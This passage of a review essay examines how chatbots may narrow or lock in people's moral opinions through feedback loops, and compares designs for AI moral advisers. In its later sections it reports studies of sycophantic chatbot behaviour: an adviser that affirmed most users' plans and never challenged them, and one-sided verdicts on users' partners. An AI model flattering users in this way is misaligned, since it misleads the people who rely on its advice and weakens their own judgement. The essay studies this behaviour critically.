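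On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. In the Ginsburg run, opinions were initially spread across a scale from 0 to 1, with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, nearly all were around 0.9.

The instructions may explain much of why opinions became less varied and more extreme. They described the authority to the simulated people as an expert, required them to take an unambiguous stance, and barred them from calling the question complex. The authority had to choose one of the group's existing beliefs, so it couldn't offer a compromise.

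The mathematical model would also have predicted a different result. Beliefs in the model are weighted averages of the evidence, so a group whose evidence was balanced around 0.5 should have settled near 0.5. Something else must have pushed the simulated group to 0.9, perhaps the ban on hedging or GPT-4.1-Nano's own opinion of Ginsburg. Running the same simulation with an authority that didn't receive the group's opinions would show how much of the convergence came from the feedback loop.

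### Looking for the loop in real conversations

The real conversations came from WildChat, a record of how 167,062 people used ChatGPT through one website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues used AI models to extract the concepts from each conversation and pick out the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion. They arranged all the concepts in a tree, with similar ones on nearby branches. Users' messages count as diverse on their main measure if two concepts picked at random tend to be far apart on the tree.

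If the loop narrows people's thinking, a new model trained on recent human data should narrow it further. So the researchers looked for a sudden change in the trend when the website switched to a new model version. They had enough data for three updates, one of GPT-4 and two of GPT-3.5. The diversity of value-laden concepts turned downward at all three.

The rest of the results are less consistent. Over the whole period, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. An analysis that followed the heaviest users individually found that diversity fell after updates, but the evidence was weak (p = .07). Five other versions of this analysis, using different measures or a different selection of data, also found declines, though only two were statistically significant.

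A bigger problem is that the study tracked which subjects people raised, not what they thought about them. Two users who ask about euthanasia, one for it and one against, have raised the same concept. Measured diversity could fall because users lost interest in religion, say, even if they disagreed as much as ever about everything else.

Even if the updates have a real effect, a loop need not be the cause. A new version may be better at some tasks or refuse others, which would change what people use it for even if the developer had not trained it on anything users wrote.

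Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they have not ruled out every other cause and don't know why diversity drops at updates. They want randomised experiments with people, which they think AI companies are well placed to run. The WildChat model versions are also old, dating from March 2023 to January 2024. The study is a reason to look for the loop in newer data, but it can't show that the loop operates today.

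### One consensus or several?

Two studies from 2026 change the assumptions about who talks to whom. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), people talk to each other as well as to an AI system that learns from their beliefs. Each person gets one piece of evidence at the start and then only averages what they hear, so people end up agreeing even without the AI. The important question is how far their consensus is from a fair average of the original evidence.

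Suppose a majority group is twice the size of a minority group. A fair average would give the majority two-thirds of the weight. If the groups mostly keep to themselves, the majority's share rises towards 80%, because members of the minority then give the majority about four times as much attention as they get in return. An AI that takes more than 80% of its training weight from the majority always makes the distortion worse. Giving the minority extra weight can help, but only when the groups are moderately segregated.

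Their main result is that if the AI updates slowly, a developer can find training weights that improve the consensus in a wide range of societies. If it updates too quickly, no range of weights will do this, because the AI mostly learns beliefs that it has just influenced. This test is demanding because the weights must help at every level of segregation in the range and for every pattern of reliance on the AI. The proof also assumes that the range includes extreme segregation. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, the range includes societies where people are over 40 times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone outside it. An AI that fails the test might therefore still improve the consensus in most real societies.

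Acemoglu and colleagues find that several specialised systems do better than a single general system, provided that each learns from the people who know its topic and influences those people the most. This advice is sensible for local health or farming but harder to follow for morals, where people can't agree on who knows the topic.

The other study, *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026), is about people choosing between competing models. It builds on an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. If each model then learns from its own users, the models may drift apart, which would give people a stronger political reason to choose between them.

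To test the second step, the researchers trained one model in each identical pair on simulated feedback from an audience of 90% Democrats and the other on feedback from an audience of 90% Republicans. On survey questions that divide the parties, the two models gave different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the model family. The differences leaned in the expected political direction in every run. With gentler training, the models disagreed on only 3% to 4% of the questions. In a smaller test, fully mixing the two audiences' feedback cut disagreement from 32% to 4%.

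Törnberg and colleagues chose such a lopsided audience to make the effect visible, not because real chatbots have one. They also haven't shown that users would notice the differences and switch. But their study suggests that a feedback loop needn't produce a single consensus. Today's commercial models mostly lean the same way politically, but a loop of this kind could make them differ enough for public opinion to split between them.

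*Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) likewise finds several possible outcomes in a simple simulation of people and models that depend on each other. In one, both improve. In another, which heavier reliance on AI makes more likely, they settle into a poor state with little variety.

### AI-written text and AI raters

An opinion can also return to training data without passing through a person's mind, because chatbots write a growing share of the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited in August 2026, and that the share was growing by about 8 percentage points a year. The estimate is based on a sample of more than five million pages and corrects for the mistakes of AI detectors. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues,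 2026) gives an earlier estimate of about 35% for websites published in mid-2025, which is higher partly because it covers only new sites.

Most of this text probably has little effect on models' morals. About four-fifths of the growth came from the least connected sites, including those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a German hair salon. The rate was only about 12% on the most central sites. The figures also include pages where someone used a chatbot to tidy up their own opinion.

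Still, AI text may narrow what models learn. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written or AI-assisted sites were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than other sites were. Similarity was low in both groups (0.070 against 0.053, where identical texts would score 1), and the study didn't look at moral opinions in particular.

The chain gets longer each time a view passes through the web. A view can go from writers to a model, then to a web page, then to another model before it reaches a user. The later model may also learn errors that earlier models added, such as the bias towards answering "no".

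Post-training can add links more directly, even when AI systems don't do the rating. Developers often train a smaller "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", as *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes. Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text on the web to have little effect on post-training, because this stage mostly uses newly generated data. But AI systems may have generated the new data too. It is unclear how much of the feedback in current training comes from AI systems. Törnberg and colleagues note that companies disclose little even about how they use feedback from their own users.

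### How lock-in differs from model collapse

The best-known worry about training on AI text is model collapse, in which models get worse as each generation learns from the output of earlier ones. Shumailov and colleagues described it in 2024. Part of the cause is sampling. If 1% of texts express an unusual view, a sample of 100 texts has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model trained only on that sample cannot pass it on. Over many generations, the output becomes homogeneous and often meaningless, according to *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025).

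Researchers disagree about whether keeping real data in the training mix prevents model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse is inevitable if models train only on AI output, but cites a proof that training stays stable when a high enough share of the data is real. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) mentions other work suggesting that adding AI text to the real data only delays collapse.

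Lock-in differs from model collapse because it works through people's beliefs. Model collapse can happen even if nobody reads what the models write, and a developer would probably notice it because the model stops working well. A model in a lock-in loop could remain fluent and popular, and its users would be especially likely to approve of its moral views because they had adopted those views themselves.

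Keeping plenty of human writing in the training data may therefore prevent model collapse without preventing lock-in. A detector can sometimes identify a paragraph that a chatbot wrote, but not one that a woman wrote in her own words after taking her opinion on assisted dying from a chatbot.

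## Can AI systems advise people without replacing their judgement?

Developers can't reliably filter second-hand opinions out of their training data, so most proposed remedies act earlier, on the advice. Philosophers have designed "artificial moral advisers", AI systems meant to help people make better moral decisions. A good design might help a user understand their decision, give them an independent check on it, or keep them from forming the same opinion as everyone else who asked. These goals can conflict. For example, advice that adapts to each user preserves variety of opinion but is a poor check on the user's mistakes.

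### Authority machines and inspiration machines

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai argue in *Rage against the authority machines* (2024) that AI moral advisers should inspire people rather than act as authorities. Suppose Sonja and Rahij are deciding whether to go for a walk, and Rahij notices that it is raining. He can tell Sonja, who will believe him because she trusts him, or he can point at the window so that she sees the rain for herself. He acts as an authority in the first case and as a source of inspiration in the second. This is essentially Hills's distinction between transmission and propagation.

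The argument starts from the idea that a system improves people morally only if it improves their motives, making them readier to do what they ought to do for its own sake. Someone who follows the system's good advice to the letter may behave better without having better motives. If the system stopped working, that person would be back where they started, or worse off if their moral skills had weakened from lack of use.

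They then borrow three objections to moral deference: Hills's, that it doesn't spread understanding; Fileva's, that people who defer leave their share of moral thinking to others; and one from Howell and other writers on virtue, that character needs practice, which people miss when they take moral advice on trust. They conclude that an adviser should give people something to think about, and that people should treat its output that way. An unreliable adviser can still do this, just as a classmate who was terrible at logic could have given Boyd's student her hint.

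The link between understanding and motivation is less certain. The man with the laptop may fully understand why his promise matters and still want the extra $100. Following advice might also improve his motives through habit, as Aristotle thought people become just by doing just things. But the case for inspiration doesn't depend on the claim about motives if moral understanding is worth having anyway.

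Landes, Voinea and Uszkai use the distinction to judge existing designs. They say the purest authority machines are "exhaustive" advisers, which do all the moral reasoning and leave people to obey. One of these would tell the man to sell to his uncle. They think "auxiliary" advisers, which apply values the user has chosen, are little better, because the machine still does most of the deliberating and gives the user no reason to question those values. They favour advisers that ask questions, and a proposed system called iSAGE that would infer users' values from their words and behaviour.

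### An adviser that asks questions

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, propose an adviser with no built-in list of values. The user always proposes a solution first and makes the final decision. The machine looks for weaknesses in the proposal, such as unsupported factual claims, vague concepts and faulty logic. It could also tell users how their view compares with common sense and the main positions in ethics, or warn them when they are short of sleep and may be thinking badly.

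Suppose the man writes that he is going to sell the laptop online because his uncle won't mind. He might read:

"How do you know he won't mind? Has he stopped looking for a laptop since you promised him yours? You said a friend let you down when she cancelled on you for a better offer. What makes this different?"

To answer, he has to find reasons, apply them and compare cases, abilities that Hills counts as part of moral understanding. Lara's *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021) argues that AI can do more than human teaching to improve people morally only if it aims to develop this capacity to decide for themselves.

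Simpler programs of this kind existed long before chatbots. Lara and Deckers describe one about Dax Cowart, a real patient with severe burns who insisted on his right to stop treatment. It showed interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother. Every so often, it asked users whether to let him die as he wished, then gave them information and perspectives that might make them reconsider.

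Lara and Deckers want their adviser not to favour any particular values, but this would be difficult. Asking whether the uncle has stopped looking draws attention to the promise, and asking what the man needs the money for draws attention to his interests. The adviser can't ask everything, so choosing questions involves a moral judgement. If a million users get the same questions, they may notice the same considerations and overlook the same ones. So asking questions probably helps understanding more than it helps diversity of opinion.

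A question can also imply a moral verdict. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai give "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" as an example of how an authority machine could assert a moral truth. "Are you sure you want to let your uncle down?" would work the same way. This makes it hard to accept their later claim that Socratic advisers avoid the risk of deference because they work through dialogue. The user can still treat the adviser as an authority and guess the expected answer from its questions.

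### An adviser built on the user's own values

People often fall short of their own moral standards because they lack time or information. A shopper who cares about animals may not know which eggs are genuinely free range. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) propose software that would take a user's principles, gather the relevant facts and recommend the option that best fits those principles. Each recommendation would be conditional on the user holding them. Moral experts would set limits so that the software couldn't recommend killing or stealing.

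The software could also rank the alternatives. The man might read:

"You ranked keeping your word above saving money. By that ranking, you should sell to your uncle. Your next best option is to ask him to release you from the promise. Selling online without telling him comes last."

This partly addresses Howell's worry that users can't tell whose values shaped an answer. It also preserves variety, because someone who ranked money first would get different advice. But it is a weak check on the user's values. A man who ranks money above everything will hear that he should take the $300, and he may now feel that his choice has passed a careful and impartial review.

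Giubilini and Savulescu expect the advice to surprise users sometimes, which could make them reconsider. If the software told a strict utilitarian to give away most of his income, he might give more than he had planned, or he might decide that he isn't a utilitarian after all. That seems right about demanding principles, but advice based on a selfish person's principles will seldom surprise him. Lara and Deckers add that users needn't understand how their values led to the recommendation, and may become less willing to question those values once a reliable machine is applying them.

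Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, developed the idea further with iSAGE. They argue that people's values change, and that people often don't know what their values are until they see how they have behaved. So they propose training a language model on what a user has written, perhaps with data from calendars, emails and bank accounts. The man might read:

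"Someone who made your past choices usually puts family before money, and would probably sell to his uncle. I'm only moderately confident, because you have put money first more often this year."

The system would explain what it had relied on, so he could disagree. If he thought the description unfair, he might learn something by working out why. Giubilini and colleagues present iSAGE as a theoretical proposal, and nobody had tested such a system for moral guidance when they wrote.

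Predicting what the man would do doesn't tell him what he should do. If he has been letting his family down for years, an accurate model will predict that he will do it again. Giubilini and colleagues acknowledge that such predictions might become self-fulfilling. Also, if advice based on values that a user has chosen encourages deference, as Landes, Voinea and Uszkai think, it is hard to see why advice based on values that a machine has inferred would not. The man is probably less able to check inferred values than ones he chose. Voinea co-wrote both papers, which may partly explain the favourable verdict.

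But a personalised adviser needn't always agree with its user. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people complete a questionnaire about their values and then read three AI advisers' replies to each of eight dilemmas. In one example, a person who puts family first wonders whether to take a promotion. One adviser recommends staying in the current job to be with the children, and another recommends staying for career reasons. The third recommends taking the promotion because the money would help support the family.

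In 40% of choices about which adviser they would want to ask, people picked the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. They picked it about 8 percentage points more often than the adviser that matched them on both, and about 10 points more often than the one that matched only on the decision. The preference weakened when people considered using the advisers for new tasks. For tasks in which the adviser would act on their behalf, people chose no adviser 38% of the time, compared with 12% when they would only consult it.

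This is some evidence that a developer could build a personalised adviser that challenges people without driving them away. The evidence is limited because Park and colleagues inferred from the questionnaire which decision a person's values favoured, and someone who values family may still have wanted the promotion. The study also measured which adviser people wanted, not whether they thought harder after reading its advice.

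### Several moral views at once

Another option is to give the user several views and let him choose. Giubilini and colleagues suggest connecting iSAGE to a committee of other models, or to models of thinkers the user admires, such as the philosopher Peter Singer. The man might read:

"A utilitarian would compare what $100 means to you with the harm to your uncle and to his trust in you. A Kantian would ask whether you could accept everyone breaking promises for a better price. Someone who stresses family loyalty would ask what your uncle has done for you."

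Offering people a list of views looks like the most direct remedy for convergence, but its effect depends heavily on who writes the list. If everyone gets the same three views, opinion may gather around those three, and views missing from the list may lose support. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested tended to leave out traditional answers unless the researchers asked for diverse values.

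The views in a list aren't independent checks on each other, either. If one model writes all three paragraphs and wrongly assumes that the uncle still needs a laptop, every paragraph may contain the same mistake. Using different models would help only where their errors differ, and those errors often overlap. The user may also choose whichever view excuses what he already wanted to do. A man tempted by the $300 could find the utilitarian paragraph convincing today, and the Kantian one when somebody breaks a promise to him.

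### Would people still defer?

Landes later co-wrote the AdviceAI study, in which adding good reasons to a recommendation did not clearly increase its effect. This is a problem for many of these designs, because people may still defer to a verdict that comes with reasons. The explanations and confidence levels in iSAGE could have little effect on a user who stops reading after "sell to his uncle".

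Withholding the verdict is a more promising remedy, because users can't take a verdict on trust if they never get one. They may still infer one from the questions, but that takes some thought. However, no experiment seems to have tested whether withholding a moral verdict teaches people anything. Researchers could give one group reasons and questions, and another group the same material plus a verdict. A week later, both groups would judge new dilemmas without help, such as whether to break a promise to give someone a lift. If the first group was better at explaining its answers and handling exceptions, that would be good evidence that withholding the verdict improves understanding.

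Experiments on factual questions suggest another reason for AI systems to be careful about giving verdicts. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people were asked six questions, with or without the option of consulting an AI system, and could always decline to answer. AI advice made them less willing to admit they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. Moral questions may be different, but "I don't know yet" is often a sensible response to a hard one, and a ready answer could discourage people from saying it.

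Showing people disagreement can change their minds. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) compared younger and older people, and found that more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgement after reading an AI model's counterarguments. The paper contrasts this with earlier research in which people gave others' advice only 20% to 30% of the weight in their judgements. The comparison is misleading because the first figure is a share of people and the second is the average weight people give to advice. The study also had no group that received counterarguments from a human.

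It is unclear whether these reversals show reflection or deference. Some participants may have noticed a consideration they had missed, and others may have assumed that the AI knew better. Researchers could separate the two by then giving participants arguments for their original view. Those who understood the arguments should be able to explain which side was stronger, while those who deferred might simply switch back.

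### Asking for the user's view first

Lara and Deckers would have the user answer first. This could restore an independent check, because the user would have their own answer to compare with the chatbot's. But if the chatbot has seen the user's answer, it may simply agree with it.

An experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this risk is real. The researchers entered about 420 people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize each would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The first two groups stated a provisional amount before the conversation.

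People in the experiment donated an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. These differences could be due to chance, although a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that ChatGPT might have reduced donations by as much as £10. People's provisional amounts strongly predicted their final ones, but this doesn't show that stating a view first protects people from influence, because everyone who got advice had stated one.

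ChatGPT directly or indirectly affirmed what people planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. It never challenged a plan outright, and human advisers did so only 3% of the time. It also seems to have adapted its advice to each person. When Maier and colleagues put the decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, it suggested donating about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £36.

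An adviser that adapts in this way does little to make opinion uniform, but its agreement is almost useless as a check on the user's view. A developer could reduce the problem by having the model commit to an answer before it sees the user's. The man would then write down his own view before reading the model's, and know that neither had influenced the other. The model's answer would still be only partly independent, because it might reflect the prejudices of the people it learned from.

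A friend may be a better check. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* recommends asking a friend as well as a language model, mainly because people who ask for moral advice often want closeness more than instruction. It also cites a speed-dating study in which people made more accurate predictions about their own date after reading about another student's experience than after reading the date's profile. Someone who once backed out of a sale to a relative could tell the man what happened next. The human advisers in the donation experiment didn't challenge people much, but they were strangers who wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with ChatGPT's 525. A friend who knows the uncle and hasn't asked the same chatbot should do better.

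### What developers say and what their models do

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and not to volunteer opinions on divisive ones, such as the ethics of abortion. Claude may decline to give an opinion even when asked. This reticence applies to questions on which informed people reasonably disagree, and Anthropic says it doesn't justify false balance.

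Anthropic also wants Claude to support independent thinking and to avoid encouraging reliance that users wouldn't endorse on reflection, partly because Claude talks to so many people that its influence differs from any one person's. It also notes that every copy of a model has the same weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so the copies' choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. This resembles the argument about many voters copying one model.

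OpenAI takes a similar approach in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec. It tells its models not to pursue their own agenda by steering users. When there are several significant views on a question, the models should describe them fairly and give more attention to the best supported.

These policies fit public controversies better than everyday dilemmas. Few people would call selling a laptop a divisive issue, so a model could follow either policy and still tell the man what to do. It could also tell people what to do about unfamiliar questions, such as whether to read a dead parent's diary, where convergence may be most likely.

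The documents describe what the companies want their models to do, which may differ from what the models actually do. The one-sided verdicts on users' partners that Sharma and colleagues found in Claude's conversations seem inconsistent with supporting independent judgement. Those conversations took place before Anthropic published the constitution, so repeating the analysis on later ones would be a good test of whether the new text made a difference. In the donation experiment, ChatGPT suggested an amount in 64% of conversations, about twice as often as human advisers did. This doesn't necessarily break OpenAI's rules, because many participants asked for advice, but it shows that a current model readily makes specific recommendations on a question of values.

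### When a verdict is the better advice

Withholding verdicts can also do harm. Suppose a care worker on a night shift sees a colleague slap a confused patient, and asks a chatbot whether she should report it. She needs to hear that she should, and how. If the chatbot tried to develop her moral judgement by asking what she meant by "wrong", it would leave the patient at risk. People like Peter, who is bad at spotting sexism, may also do better with a reliable adviser's verdict than with questions.

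Refusing to answer may not even prevent deference. A user who wants a verdict can ask a different chatbot, which may be more willing to flatter him. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai admit that inspiration machines go against the usual expectation that AI assistants will make life easier. Thinking about one's own inconsistencies is tiring and sometimes infuriating, and a company that depends on users' approval has little reason to sell a product that makes them do it.

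Whether a chatbot should give a verdict or ask questions probably depends on the situation. The case for a verdict is strongest when a mistake would seriously harm somebody else and there is little time to think. Questions are more useful when the user has time and will face similar decisions again. They suit the laptop dilemma well, since the stakes are low and most people make promises all their lives. A chatbot could misjudge which kind of situation it is dealing with, especially if the user leaves out something important.

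A list of views can be misleading even when there is plenty of time. Suppose the man knows that the laptop's battery has twice started smoking, and asks whether he needs to mention this to his uncle. A reply that gave equal space to honesty, self-interest and family loyalty would make the answer look uncertain when it isn't. He should tell his uncle about the battery, and a good adviser would say so and explain why.
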